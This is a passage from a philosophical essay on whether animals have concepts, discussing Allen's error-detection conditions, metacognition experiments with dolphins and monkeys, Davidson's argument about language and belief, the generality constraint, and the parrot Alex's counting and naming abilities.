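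A state that has content can be wrong. If the ants' response to oleic acid spread because it kept nests clear of corpses, then on Millikan's theory the state that the acid produces in a worker means something like "dead nestmate". A worker that carries off a living nestmate daubed with the acid is then making a mistake, not just responding correctly to a chemical, but she has no way to discover the mistake.

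## Noticing and correcting mistakes

The horse may be better able than the ant to discover its mistake. Suppose it bolts from the scented coat, stops at the far fence, looks back, and sees its owner but no bear. If the horse can learn from this that the scent misled it, it seems to have some grasp of what the scent was a sign of.

### Allen's three conditions

Allen built his 1999 proposal on this kind of learning. He thought it reasonable to attribute a concept of X to an animal if the animal

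1. systematically tells some Xs from some things that are not Xs,
2. can detect some of its own mistakes in telling them apart, and
3. can learn to tell them apart better because it detects those mistakes.

Herrnstein's pigeons got better with training at telling pictures of trees from other pictures. But they learned which pecks were right by getting food for them, so their improvement doesn't show that they could detect a mistake themselves. Young vervets give fewer false alarms as they grow up, but perhaps only because other monkeys ignore the false ones.

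According to Allen, only an internal representation can explain how an animal detects its own errors. When a horse mistakes a coat for a bear because of its smell and then realises its mistake, the coat still smells the same. If the horse had only the current smell to go on, it would have nothing to check that smell against. It must therefore have a standard of what bears are like that is separate from what it currently perceives, and Allen argued that this standard deserves to be called a concept.

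The horse at the fence doesn't yet prove that an animal has noticed a mistake, because the horse sees something new, its owner, when it looks back. The sight of its owner may simply calm it, in which case one perception has overridden another and the horse hasn't compared anything with a standard. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to show that the owner calms the horse only when the scene gives it reason to think that no bear is there.

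Allen presented the conditions as good grounds for attributing a concept, not as a definition, and called the approach empirical. One objection is that the proposal's central claim is conceptual. Experiments can show whether an animal meets all three conditions, but not whether meeting them is enough to credit it with a concept. Allen's comparison with bloody socks is also imperfect, because people know what murder is before they look at any socks, whereas it is far from settled what an animal's concept would be. The conditions therefore help to decide what will count as one. The objection seems right, though it doesn't make the conditions useless. Someone with a stricter idea of concepts can accept all the data and still deny that the animal has any.

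### A fading fear and a spam filter

Whether extinction shows that an animal has detected a mistake depends on what counts as detecting one. Extinction is the gradual loss of a learned response when the expected outcome stops occurring. For example, a rat that has learned to fear a tone because a shock followed it will become less afraid if it keeps hearing the tone without the shock.

A rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 describes this kind of learning. Let V be how strongly the horse expects danger when it smells bear. After each encounter,

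new V = V + a × (outcome − V),

where the outcome is 1 if danger follows and 0 if it doesn't, and a is the speed of learning. The term in brackets is a prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the horse expected. If V starts at 1 and a is 0.2, every harmless coat reduces V by a fifth. After five coats V is about 0.33, and after 20 it is about 0.01.

This horse has changed its behaviour because of an error, but it hasn't become any better at telling bears from coats. It now ignores the scent of a real bear too, so it fails Allen's third condition. (Real extinction is less complete than the rule implies, since the fear often returns after a rest or in a new place.)

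However, the same rule can produce better discrimination. Suppose the coat also smells of wool, and the horse keeps meeting real bears as well as the coat. When several cues are present, the rule adds their values and compares the total with the outcome. Over time, the value of bear scent settles at 1 and the value of wool at −1. The horse then runs when it smells only bear, because the total is 1, and stays when it also smells wool, because the total is 0. If a prediction error counts as detecting a mistake, this horse meets all three conditions, although it has only learned a value for each smell and adds the two together.

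Allen could reply that the horse has registered that nothing bad followed, but has not discovered its mistake in taking the coat for a bear. A placid bear that ignored the horse would have produced the same prediction error as the coat, even though the horse would have been right to take it for a bear. The second condition is about classification errors, so an animal that meets it should learn different things from a harmless bear and from something that only smelled like one.

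A spam filter that learns from its user is the other simple case. It adds up weights for the words in a message and sends the message to the spam folder if the total is high. When the user moves a wedding invitation back to the inbox, the filter lowers the weights of the words in it and makes fewer such mistakes afterwards. But the user detected the mistake, so the filter fails the second condition. It also fails the third, because its improvement didn't come from its own detection. When a language model changes its answer after a user objects, it may likewise not have detected a mistake itself.

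An engineer could easily build a spam filter that corrects itself without the user's help. If the words in a message suggested spam but the user often wrote to the sender, the filter would classify the message as legitimate and adjust the weights it gives those words. This filter literally meets Allen's conditions, since it detects some of its own classification errors and improves as a result, yet hardly anyone would say it knows what spam is. Allen can reply that self-correction is good grounds for attributing a concept but can be outweighed by other evidence, and in this case an engineer can explain everything the filter does. If so, self-correction is most persuasive as evidence in creatures whose inner workings nobody understands well, and researchers have to look carefully at how the animal corrects itself.

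### A dead infant's call

In 1991, Allen and Hauser described two experiments to test for this kind of flexibility in how animals respond to death. They presented both as thought experiments to focus on the problems of method, though they acknowledged that both would also raise ethical problems.

For the first, researchers would record the distress calls of infant vervets. If an infant died, they would later play its call to its mother from a hidden loudspeaker. She might look towards the loudspeaker, as she would have when the infant was alive. She might become agitated and start to search. Or she might carry on with what she was doing.

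If a mother merely looked when she heard her dead infant's call, the result would be no evidence that she had a concept of death, though it wouldn't show that she lacked one. Agitation would be ambiguous, because she might think her infant was nearby or be startled to hear an infant she knew was dead. To separate these explanations, Allen and Hauser would compare a mother who had seen a leopard carry off her infant with a female who knew only that the infant was no longer around. If the mother's agitation came from surprise at hearing a dead infant, the other female wouldn't necessarily be agitated.

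Allen and Hauser thought it would be most interesting if the mother did nothing. Young vervets are rarely apart from the group for more than an hour or two, so a mother who believed her infant was only missing would have good reason to search when she heard its call days later. A mother who did nothing might have understood that her infant would never come back, which would spare her a useless search.

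But a mother might also do nothing because she didn't hear the call, was busy, or took it for another infant's. Or she might have lost the habit of responding. Allen and Hauser assumed the change would be too quick for that, and mentioned unpublished observations by Hauser suggesting that vervets do change this quickly. They also quote a description of baboon mothers who carry a dead infant for about three days and then leave it on the ground for longer and longer periods while they feed. Such a gradual change could be a habit wearing off. But if a vervet that had watched the leopard stopped responding the same day, while one that had seen nothing kept searching, a fading habit would be a poor explanation.

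Even then, the mother might have lost interest in all infants. The researchers could test this by playing her the call of another female's living infant. In the earlier playbacks, female vervets that heard such a call usually looked towards the infant's mother. If the bereaved mother still did this, she would have stopped responding only to the infant that had died.

### A drugged animal that revives

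The other experiment would work with many more species, because it doesn't depend on mothers recognising calls. Researchers would give one animal a drug that made it unconscious and weakened its vital signs, so that its companions treated it as dead. It would then revive in front of them. Some time later, the researchers would drug the same animal again and, finally, a different one. Allen and Hauser considered these results:

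| Companions' behaviour after the first revival | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| They treat every drugged animal as dead | They don't distinguish death from its outward signs |
| They respond differently to the first animal, but treat the other as dead | They think the first animal is pretending, or they can't extend what they learned |
| They respond differently to both animals | They have changed what they accept as evidence of death |

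The last result would be the strongest evidence for a concept, but the companions might just have become used to motionless bodies. Allen and Hauser therefore wanted to check that the companions still responded normally to better evidence of death, such as having seen the animal killed. This control helps, though a violent death also involves blood and panic, which could cause a reaction on their own. It would be more convincing if the companions' response to a motionless body depended on whether they had seen the animal attacked an hour earlier, since the body could look the same in both cases.

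### The coat, the hay and the bear

One can adapt the drug experiment to the horse without drugging anyone. The experimenter would first let the horse meet a bear-scented coat 20 times, with time to look around and find no bear. Next would come a bale of hay with bear scent on it. Last would come a real bear, safely fenced in, hidden from view and upwind, so that its scent reached the horse. The results would depend on what the horse had learned from the coat:

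| What the horse has learned | The coat, after 20 meetings | The scented hay | The hidden bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| To fear the scent less | Stays calm | Stays calm | Stays calm |
| That the coat is safe | Stays calm | Bolts | Bolts |
| That things other than bears can carry the scent | Stays calm | Investigates, then settles | Looks for a source, finds none and leaves |

Hay is better than a second coat or a saddle blanket because it doesn't have to smell of wool or people. With a coat or blanket, the horse could treat those smells as signs of safety, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule allows, and pass the test without having learned anything about bears.

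A comparison group could test whether horses distinguish a harmless bear from something that isn't a bear. These horses would meet placid bears behind a fence 20 times, instead of the coat, so the scent would have led to no harm in either group. The experimenter would then play both groups a bear's growl, which all the horses had learned to fear before the experiment but had not heard during it. If the horses had learned only what follows the scent, the two groups should be equally frightened. If they had learned about bears, the horses that met placid bears should be calmer when they hear the growl, while those that met the coat should fear it as much as before, because learning that the coat isn't a bear gives them no reason to think bears are safe.

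### Knowing when one is unsure

A horse that looked around before deciding whether to run would seem unsure whether a bear was there. Psychologists have tested whether animals can tell when they are likely to be wrong, an ability they call uncertainty monitoring. It is one form of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own mental processes.

In the first experiment of this kind, which J. David Smith and others published in 1995, a dolphin heard a tone between 1,200 and 2,100 hertz. It had to press one paddle if the tone was 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower. The closer a lower tone came to 2,100 hertz, the more mistakes the dolphin made. The researchers then added a third paddle, which let the dolphin skip the tone and hear an easy one of 1,200 hertz instead. The dolphin rarely skipped the lowest tones, but it skipped more often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz. It also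 tended to hesitate over the difficult tones.

Smith, Shields and Washburn suggested in *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition* (2004) that animals in such experiments respond to a feeling of uncertainty. Hampton argued in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009) that associative learning and other simple mechanisms can explain many of the results. The dolphin, for example, may have avoided tones near 2,100 hertz because it had learned that it seldom earned a reward after them.

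To illustrate this explanation with invented numbers, suppose the dolphin is right 97% of the time at 1,500 hertz, 85% at 2,000 and 55% at 2,090. Pressing the third paddle skips the trial and leads to an almost certain reward, but the delay makes that reward worth only 0.8 of an immediate one. A dolphin that had learned only the average payoff of each tone would answer at 1,500 and 2,000 hertz, where the payoff is above 0.8, and skip at 2,090, where it is below. It would therefore skip exactly the tones it found difficult without recognising its own uncertainty. Hampton suggested testing the dolphin on a new range, such as 3,100 hertz against lower tones. A dolphin that recognised its own uncertainty should skip the difficult tones there at once, whereas one that had learned which tones to avoid would have to learn this again for the new tones.

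The dolphin may also have learned to use its own hesitation as a cue, pressing the third paddle whenever it hesitated, without any awareness of why. Or, because all three paddles were available at once, it may have been more likely to press the third when it had little inclination to press either of the others.

Other experiments exclude some of these explanations. In one study, monkeys bet tokens on each answer after giving it but before learning whether it was right. They bet more after easy tests than after difficult ones, and still did when the researchers switched from tests of perception to tests of memory. This comes close to Allen's second condition, because the monkeys seemed to know that they had made a mistake without being told. But Hampton pointed out that they also took longer over wrong answers, so they could have based their bets on how slow they had been.

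The best evidence comes from Hampton's experiment with rhesus monkeys, published in 2001. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test. If it took the test and picked out the picture, it got a favourite food. If it declined, it was guaranteed a less attractive food. On some trials it had to take the test. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. They declined more often after long delays, and overwhelmingly declined when the researchers had shown them no picture.

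The monkeys couldn't have relied on particular pictures, since these changed every day. They also had to decide whether to take the test before they saw it, so they couldn't have based the decision on hesitating over the answers. Hampton considered it possible that they recognised when they were attentive rather than whether they remembered anything. But they consistently declined the test when there had been no picture, so on this explanation seeing the picture would have to be what made them attentive. He tentatively concluded that the monkeys had access to their own memory.

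In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues accept that the associative explanation could account for results from some of the experimental designs. Smith and others had already tried in 2006 to separate animals' uncertainty from the rewards they received. One of their two monkeys responded in a way that didn't depend on the feedback.

A monkey might be able to tell that it remembers a picture of a bear without taking it for a picture of anything, so it can know what it remembers without having a concept of what it has seen. Animals may also correct mistakes without monitoring their own minds. Chimpanzees, orangutans and rhesus monkeys look down a set of tubes before choosing one if they haven't seen where the food went, and usually choose straight away if they have. Hampton allows that knowing where the food is may simply make them reach for it before they do anything else. Still,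 if a horse couldn't tell from the scent whether a bear was there and looked for one, an observer would learn more than if the horse just hesitated, because where it looked would reveal something about what it expected to find.

### Mistakes without language

In *Rational Animals* (1982), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that creatures without language have no beliefs or other thoughts. He began with a story by Norman Malcolm about a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought it natural, and right, to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

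Davidson asked which belief the dog was supposed to have. The oak happened to be the oldest tree in sight, so did the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? The question makes sense for a person, who can believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree, but it is hard to know what would count as an answer for the dog. It is also unclear whether the dog can think of anything as a tree. Doing so doesn't require any particular list of beliefs, but someone who had no beliefs about trees growing, needing water, having leaves or burning would not be thinking about trees.

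Davidson admitted that this suggests only that there probably can't be *much* thought without language. He therefore added a further argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Any creature that has thoughts has beliefs, and to have one belief it must have many.
2. To have a belief, it must have the concept of belief, which includes understanding that a belief can be false.
3. Surprise shows what this involves. Someone who is surprised to find no coin in their pocket comes to believe that their earlier belief was wrong.
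4. To think of a belief as wrong, one needs the concept of objective truth, of how things are whatever anyone believes.
5. A creature can have that concept only if it shares a world with others through language.
6. So a creature without language has no thoughts.

An animal that meets Allen's conditions challenges the fifth step, because it seems to distinguish how things are from how it took them to be without having language. The article *Davidson's Master Argument* makes the same challenge with experiments on infants. Karen Wynn showed babies as young as five months a toy, hid it behind a screen and then added a second toy. When the screen dropped, the babies looked longer if they saw one toy than if they saw two. Monkeys also look longer at results they shouldn't expect. If these longer looks show surprise, then surprise doesn't require language. And if surprise requires the concept of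 truth, that concept doesn't require language either.

Davidson's defenders can answer that an animal can correct a mistake without being aware of it as a mistake. Davidson's own example of a heat-seeking missile supports them. Someone who didn't know how the missile worked might explain its movements by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed it was on the way to one. This might be the best explanation that person has, but it would be false. The missile also corrects its course whenever it drifts off target, and nobody thinks it regards its earlier course as an error. Likewise, a baby's longer look might show only that what it sees doesn't match what it expected. The prediction error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule is the same kind of mismatch.

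This is a good answer about babies' looking times, but it makes the argument depend more on the second step. If a creature can detect and correct an error without the concept of belief, it is unclear why it would need that concept to believe anything. *Davidson's Master Argument* points out that people have many beliefs about which they have no further beliefs, and that we would expect the ability to believe things to come before the ability to have beliefs about beliefs. Many psychologists also think that children don't fully understand false beliefs until about the age of four, yet two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". If Davidson meant that having the concept of belief requires this full understanding, he would have to deny that these children have beliefs. If he meant that it requires something less, it is fair to ask why a horse that checks for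 a bear and changes its mind doesn't have the concept.

Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads Davidson as a sceptic who held only that nobody could ever confirm that creatures without language think. That position would be easier to defend, but the reading is hard to reconcile with Davidson's statement that "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language." Even on Couto's reading, Davidson disagrees with Allen, who thought that the right behaviour could make it reasonable to attribute a concept.

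Self-correction is a weaker answer to Davidson's point about the oak. A horse might learn to check for a bear whenever it smells one, and get better at telling bears from coats, without expecting a bear to eat, sleep, climb or have cubs. Davidson would say that this horse has no beliefs about bears, because it lacks the other beliefs that would make a belief about bears in particular.

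## Drawing inferences and forming new combinations

Davidson thought that a dog could believe something about a tree only if it had other beliefs about trees. The philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom built a theory of concepts on a similar idea. They held that a creature that picks out red things has no concept of red unless it also understands what follows from something being red and what that rules out. Gareth Evans added that a thinker must be able to combine a concept with their other concepts to form new thoughts. Both conditions seem to require language, so a parrot that could answer questions in English is an interesting test case.

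### The parrot and the thermostat

Brandom's usual example is a parrot trained to say "red" in response to red things. The parrot may be right every time, but so may a thermostat that beeps whenever a room gets cold, and Brandom thinks neither response means anything to the thing that makes it. *What Frege asked Alex the parrot* (Nelson, 2019) quotes his explanation that the parrot doesn't treat "that's red" as incompatible with "that's green", as following from "that's scarlet", or as implying "that's coloured".

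Brandom thinks that having a concept means knowing both when it applies and what follows when it does. The trained parrot knows at most when to say "red". He also ties concepts to language, because he thinks words get their content from their use in a "game of giving and asking for reasons".

Sellars had a similar view of meaning, which Nelson's *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities* explains with three kinds of move. Someone who sees a bear and shouts "Bear!" moves from the world into language. Concluding that the food isn't safe in the tent is a move within language, and hanging the food from a branch is a move from language back to the world. The word's meaning is its role in all these moves. The trained parrot makes only the first kind. The horse does something like the first and third when it smells the bear and runs, but it may do nothing like the second.

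If the parrot's trainer also taught it to say "not green" after every "red", it would reach a correct conclusion, but perhaps only by making one trained sound after another. Brandom can reply that a habit isn't enough, because an inference can be right or wrong by a standard. But then it is hard to see how an animal's behaviour could show that it was following a standard. Nelson points out that if no behaviour could show this, there might be people who acted exactly as we do without following any standards, and we could never tell who they were. He doesn't think Brandom is committed to this, because Brandom holds that standards arise out of what creatures do and are disposed to do. If so, experiments are relevant to whether an animal is following a standard.

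### What follows from "bear"

One would expect someone with the concept of a bear to make inferences like these:

| Connection | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reasons to think that something is a bear | It is a grizzly. It left these claw marks. A ranger said so. |
| What follows if it is one | It is an animal. It eats and sleeps. It was once a cub. It still exists when it walks out of sight. |
| What this rules out | It is a wolf. It is a bush. It is a coat. |

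A language model can list such inferences at once, although models sometimes fail to draw conclusions from what they have written. Few people would get every inference on a longer list right, so the theory must specify how many a thinker has to get right to have the concept.

Treating every inference a person accepts about bears as essential to their concept of a bear leads to the holism objection. Anna and Ben would share the concept only if they accepted exactly the same inferences. A zoologist and a six-year-old would then never share it. If Anna learned that bears eat moths, she would lose her old concept and acquire a new one. She and Ben couldn't even disagree about whether bears are dangerous, since they would mean different things by "bear".

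The usual reply is that Anna and Ben share the concept as long as both of their sets contain K, a small core of central inferences. It is hard to decide what belongs in K. Even "It is an animal", which looks like the safest choice, is open to doubt. Hilary Putnam imagined finding out that cats had always been robots controlled from Mars. People who found this out would have learned something astonishing about cats, and it seems wrong to say that they had never had any thoughts about cats before.

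A more flexible reply is that a thinker must make enough of the central inferences, though no single one is essential. This makes the boundary vague, but that may be acceptable, since Brandom himself wrote that having concepts is "not an all-or-none affair". Nelson adds that the threshold must not be arbitrary, and must not be the number of inferences a typical adult human makes, since that would exclude animals by definition.

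Even a horse might show that it grasps some of these connections. Wolves usually hunt in packs, and adult bears usually live alone. Suppose a horse that has met both hears something large in the bushes. If it smells wolf, it should keep watching for more animals after spotting one, but if it smells bear, it should stop looking for others once it has spotted one. That would be evidence of an inference from "it's a bear" to "there probably isn't a pack", though an experimenter would want to check whether the horse had simply learned to look around longer after smelling wolf.

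### The generality constraint

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans asked what makes a thought different from a single undivided reaction. His answer was that thinking "a is F" uses two abilities, one for thinking of a and one for thinking of something as F, and that a thinker can use each of them in other thoughts. Hence the generality constraint:

- If a thinker can think that a is F, they can also think that a is G, for every property G of which they have a concept.
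- They can also think that b is F, for every individual b that they can think about.

Ten abilities to think about individuals and ten to think about properties give 10 × 10 = 100 thoughts. Evans's formulation is about individuals, such as Bruno, but it can also be applied to kinds. If a horse can think "a bear is near" and also has the concepts of a wolf and of being asleep, it must be able to think "a wolf is near", "a bear is asleep" and "a wolf is asleep", even if it never does.

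If the horse's alarm is instead a single state that means roughly "bear near!", no part of it stands for bears, so the horse has nothing it could reuse to think of a bear as asleep. Under the constraint, the alarm then isn't a thought made up of concepts, even if a theory like Millikan's implies that it is about bears.

The constraint sets no minimum number of concepts. A horse whose only concepts were of bears and of being near would meet it trivially, because it would have nothing else to combine. To test whether a horse can combine concepts, an experimenter could let it learn how to behave around a bear that is awake, a bear that is asleep and a wolf that is awake, and then see what it does when it first meets a sleeping wolf.

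If the horse walked calmly past the sleeping wolf, it might only have added up values, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule does. Say a waking bear has a danger value of 0.9, a sleeping bear 0.3 and a waking wolf 0.8. Sleep lowers the bear's value by 0.6, so the horse gives the sleeping wolf 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and stays calm. A more informative test would use situations that have the same parts in a different arrangement. "The bear is chasing the wolf" and "the wolf is chasing the bear" contain the same parts, so their values add up to the same total. But a horse that understood the difference should expect the wolf to come out of the trees first when the bear is chasing it, and the bear to come out first when the wolf is chasing.

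*Varieties of the generality constraint* recounts that Evans, and later Christopher Peacocke, used the constraint to guide theories of human thought. Philosophers such as Peter Carruthers and Elisabeth Camp have since applied it to other creatures. The paper warns that arguments go wrong when people don't specify which version of the constraint they mean. The strictest version requires anyone who can think about the number seven and about sleep to be able to think that the number seven is asleep. Some philosophers would exempt such nonsense, but Camp has argued that people can understand it because they can work out what would follow from it.

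People can combine almost any words in a sentence, but that may not show that they can combine thoughts as freely as the constraint requires. Salje (2019), in *Talking Our Way To Systematicity*, tried three ways to argue from free combination in language to free combination in thought, and concluded that the step is much harder to justify than it looks. If so, a talking animal's new combinations of words don't by themselves show that it can form new thoughts, and we shouldn't hold animals to a standard that people may not meet.

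### Camp's weaker requirement

In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), Camp required that a thinker be able to form many, though not necessarily all, of the thoughts that combining its abilities would allow. It must also be able to form them without having the situation they describe in front of it. A creature can meet both requirements to different degrees, since it may combine few elements or many, and may depend more or less on what it currently perceives.

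Camp doesn't think either requirement needs language. Her main example comes from the baboons that Cheney and Seyfarth studied in Botswana. Female baboons inherit their rank, so whole families outrank other families, and the members of each family are ranked too. When baboons hear recordings in which a low-ranking female seems to threaten a high-ranking one, they look towards the loudspeaker longer than when the calls fit the hierarchy. They react even more strongly when the apparent rank reversal is between families.

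Some researchers concluded that baboons must think in something like sentences. Camp suggested that they could instead think with a branching diagram, like a family tree. A baboon could put any individual at any place in the diagram, so it could represent many hierarchies, including ones it had never encountered. But the diagram cannot represent that a female is asleep or likes figs. The baboon would therefore combine elements systematically without language, but only in thoughts about family and rank.

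Honeybees show why Camp's second requirement matters. Their dance can combine any of many directions with any of many distances. Carruthers has argued on similar grounds that bees satisfy a reasonable version of the constraint. But if a bee can use this information only to fly to flowers or to dance about them, it falls well short of a creature that can think about flowers when it isn't looking for food.

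Camp's account is useful for the horse that has smelled bear by the river all week. If the horse avoids the river while on a hill where no scent reaches it, its behaviour depends on a bear it isn't perceiving. That would still be a small achievement by Camp's standard, because we would also need to see whether the horse could combine what it knows about bears with a new place or activity.

### Alex: one object and several questions

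Alex was an African grey parrot that the psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained and tested for about 30 years. According to Pepperberg, he learned labels for more than 50 objects, seven colours, five shapes and quantities up to six, as well as the categories "colour", "shape" and "material".

Alex learned mostly by watching. A trainer would show another person an object that interested Alex and ask what colour it was. If the person answered correctly, the trainer praised them and gave them the object. If they answered wrongly, the trainer scolded them and briefly hid it. The two people sometimes exchanged roles, and Alex joined in. The method is called the model/rival technique because the other person was both a model for Alex and a rival for the trainer's attention.

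In *Animal Minds and the Possession of Concepts* (2007), Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels proposed four conditions for having a concept of a perceptible property such as red. Alex seems to meet all of them:

| Condition, for the concept of red | What Alex did |
|---|---|
| A stable representation of red across different objects | Used colour words for many objects, including ones outside his training |
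| An ability to represent other properties of the same object | Named the object's shape or material as well |
| An ability to pick out the redness without its standing out by itself | Named the colour or the shape, depending on the question |
| A place for red among related concepts, as a colour and not, say, as a sign of danger | Learned "colour" as a category for red, green and the rest |

Alex differs most clearly from the trained parrot in Brandom's example on the third condition. When Pepperberg held up a green triangle, he said "green" if she asked "What colour?" and "three-corner" if she asked "What shape?" He saw the same object both times, so what he saw can't fully explain what he said. Newen and Bartels report that he classified objects by colour, shape and material with 85% success.

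Evidence for the fourth condition comes from a task in which Alex had to name a category. In *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, Pepperberg (1987) describes showing him pairs of objects and asking "What's same?" or "What's different?" He had to answer "colour", "shape" or "mah-mah", his word for matter. If he was asked what was the same about a red key and a red ball, "red" would have been the wrong answer, because he had to compare the objects and say in which respect they were alike.

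Newen and Bartels concluded that grey parrots and apes have conceptual representations, which they place between simple responses to stimuli and full propositional thoughts. They present their conditions for having these representations as necessary. A factory machine with a switch for sorting by colour or by shape arguably meets them too, because it has stable ways of detecting red and round, it can apply both to one object, and the switch determines which result it uses. The machine isn't a counterexample to the claim that the conditions are necessary, but it suggests that meeting them isn't enough to show that the parrot Alex had concepts.

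Brandom would object, for a different reason, that Alex could answer both questions without making an inference, because nothing about an object's shape follows from its being green. Nelson agrees, and thinks that inferentialists, who hold that inferences determine what concepts are, should look instead at what Alex did with numbers.

### How many red things?

Nelson's argument starts from a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege. If someone hands you a pack of cards and asks "How many?", you can't answer until you know whether to count cards, packs or points. Frege concluded that a statement of number says something about a concept. For example, "there are two red things on the tray" means that exactly two things fall under the concept *red thing on the tray*. If Fx means that x is a red thing on the tray, the statement is

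∃x∃y (Fx & Fy & x ≠ y & ∀z (Fz → (z = x ∨ z = y))).

In words, there is a red thing x and a different red thing y, and every red thing is either x or y. Nelson claims that nobody can answer "How many red things?" without connecting a number with a concept, and that this is an inferential connection of the kind Brandom asks for. He doesn't claim that Alex knew any logic.

Alex's results were good, according to Nelson, who draws on Pepperberg's reports:

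| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Say how many objects there are, up to six | 78.9% |
| Count one kind of object in a mixture of two kinds | 70% in the initial trials |
| Add the objects under two cups after seeing each group separately | 84.3% on the first trial of each sum |
| Add numerals hidden under two cups | 75% in the initial trials |
| Answer "What colour is six?" about a mixture of different quantities | 87.9% |

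Pepperberg also asked the parrot Alex how many objects had two given properties, such as how many pieces of blue wood there were among blue wool, red wood and red wool. He did about as well as people do. His errors suggested that he may have taken in the quantity at a glance instead of counting, but he still had to combine a colour with a kind of object to know which ones to include. The task is therefore also relevant to Evans's constraint, though it covers only a small range of combinations.

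Frege's formula is of limited help to Nelson because it only specifies what must be true for the answer "two" to be correct, not how Alex arrived at it. A coin-counting machine that finds two pennies in a pile of change is also right only if exactly two things in the pile are pennies, but few people would say the machine has the concept of a penny. The formula shows what a numerical judgement involves, so we can apply it to Alex only if we already have reason to think he was making judgements.

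The question "What colour is six?" is better evidence, because it tests whether Alex understood a consequence of the number word. Some children can answer "How many marbles?" but fail when asked for three marbles. They seem to know when to say "three" without knowing what follows from it. Alex had learned to go from objects to a number. For the new question, he had to start with the number, find the set of that size and name its colour. Pepperberg hadn't trained him for this task, and he made no mistakes in his first ten trials. Even if he had only three colours to choose from each time, he would guess ten in a row correctly only about once in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 attempts.

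During these tests, Pepperberg asked Alex "What colour is five?" when there was no set of five on the tray, and he answered "none". Nobody had trained him to use the word in this way. To answer correctly, he had to reject every colour on the tray instead of naming the nearest match. His answer is also some evidence about which quantities he took a number to exclude.

Alex's understanding had gaps. When there were five objects under one cup and nothing under the other, he kept answering "six", even after being corrected. When there was nothing under either cup, he sometimes refused to answer and sometimes said "one". Further tests suggested that he used "none" to mean that a set someone had asked for was absent, not to mean the number zero. Nelson nevertheless argues that doing sums shows an ability to treat numbers as things in their own right. Sums of no more than six objects seem weak evidence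 for this, since Alex might have solved them by picturing the two groups together.

The evidence is much better for Nelson's more modest claim that Alex grasped some inferential connections in both directions. If that claim is right, Brandom has to either accept that at least one parrot had some conceptual abilities or say what was missing, without just requiring more of whatever people do. But he could fairly ask for a test of his own example. A trainer might tell a parrot that the key under a cup is red, then show it a green key and ask whether it is the same one. The parrot's answer would show whether it took "red" to exclude "green" when it couldn't see the first key.

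### Cues and training

Animals can produce correct answers without understanding the questions. Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in the early twentieth century, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans couldn't answer when the questioner didn't know the answer. Questioners tensed as he tapped and relaxed slightly when he reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw them relax.

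That cue wouldn't have helped Alex, because he answered with a single word instead of tapping until someone relaxed. A questioner would have had to unintentionally signal the specific word, such as "six" or "green". Nelson lists several precautions against this. Pepperberg randomised the order of the questions and mixed different types of question within a session. The people who judged what Alex had said could not see the object, and researchers from other universities evaluated recordings. Pepperberg's birds also sometimes repeated a correct answer after a trainer had wrongly scolded them for it, which is hard to explain if they were following the trainer's signals.

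The trials were still not fully blind. Pepperberg had tried putting the object in a box so that only the bird could see it, but she couldn't hold the birds' attention. Nelson replies that experimenters often test young children on a parent's lap, with no barrier between the child and the experimenter. This is a reason to treat both kinds of study with the same caution, but it doesn't make the results with Alex more reliable. Alex could still have used subtle cues, though they would have to carry far more information than the ones Hans used.

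Another worry is that 30 years of training could build up many separate habits that together look like understanding. Alex's results on new tasks, especially his first ten answers to "What colour is six?", count against this. His number words also carried over from one use to another. He first learned "three" and "four" as names for shapes with that many corners, and "two" and "five" as words for quantities. However, his trainers did teach him to connect the two uses. When he called a wooden triangle "three wood", they held up three pieces of wood to show him the difference.

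Alex also made up words. Hudin (2009), in *Did Alex Have Language?*, reports that he called an almond a "corknut" and a cake "yummy bread". Trainers had given him bananas, cherries and grapes before they tried to teach him "apple", and he insisted on calling an apple a "banerry". Hudin thinks he combined "banana" and "cherry" because an apple is pale inside like a banana and red outside like a cherry. That would be an impressive new combination, but Alex may have just been playing with familiar sounds, and people can often find a resemblance afterwards to explain a lucky result. Hudin's explanation would be much stronger if Alex had regularly given unfamiliar fruits names that fitted them when many other names were equally easy to say.

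Alex used about 150 words, mostly in short patterns such as "want" plus an object's name. Pepperberg told Hudin that she didn't really think he had language, as he couldn't hold a regular conversation. Herbert Terrace, who studies animal cognition, also had doubts about whether Alex could think. Modern Psychologist's *Do Animals and Computers have Minds?* quotes him as saying that "in every situation, there is an external stimulus that guides his response." By Camp's standard this is a serious objection, since Alex usually spoke about objects in front of him. His requests for absent nuts are an exception, but a hungry bird can ask for a nut without being able to think much else about it.

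### Concepts without language

Some researchers doubt that we can properly ascribe concepts to animals without language. According to Newen and Bartels, Chater and Heyes (1994) distinguished three theories of what a concept is: a definition, a set of remembered examples, or a prototype, meaning a typical member that the thinker compares new cases with. They argued that only prototypes make sense without language, but that it is often impossible to tell whether an animal is using a prototype or has just learned to respond to similar stimuli. They concluded that we should prefer the simpler explanation and not credit the animal with a concept.

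The point about prototypes fairly summarizes the problem with experiments on pigeons and photographs of trees. The claim that remembered examples require language is less convincing, because pigeons seem to use them to sort new pictures. "Often impossible" also leaves room for better experiments, which could test for abilities that a prototype alone wouldn't provide, such as sensitivity to relations or to the question someone has asked. Overall similarity between stimuli can't easily explain these abilities.

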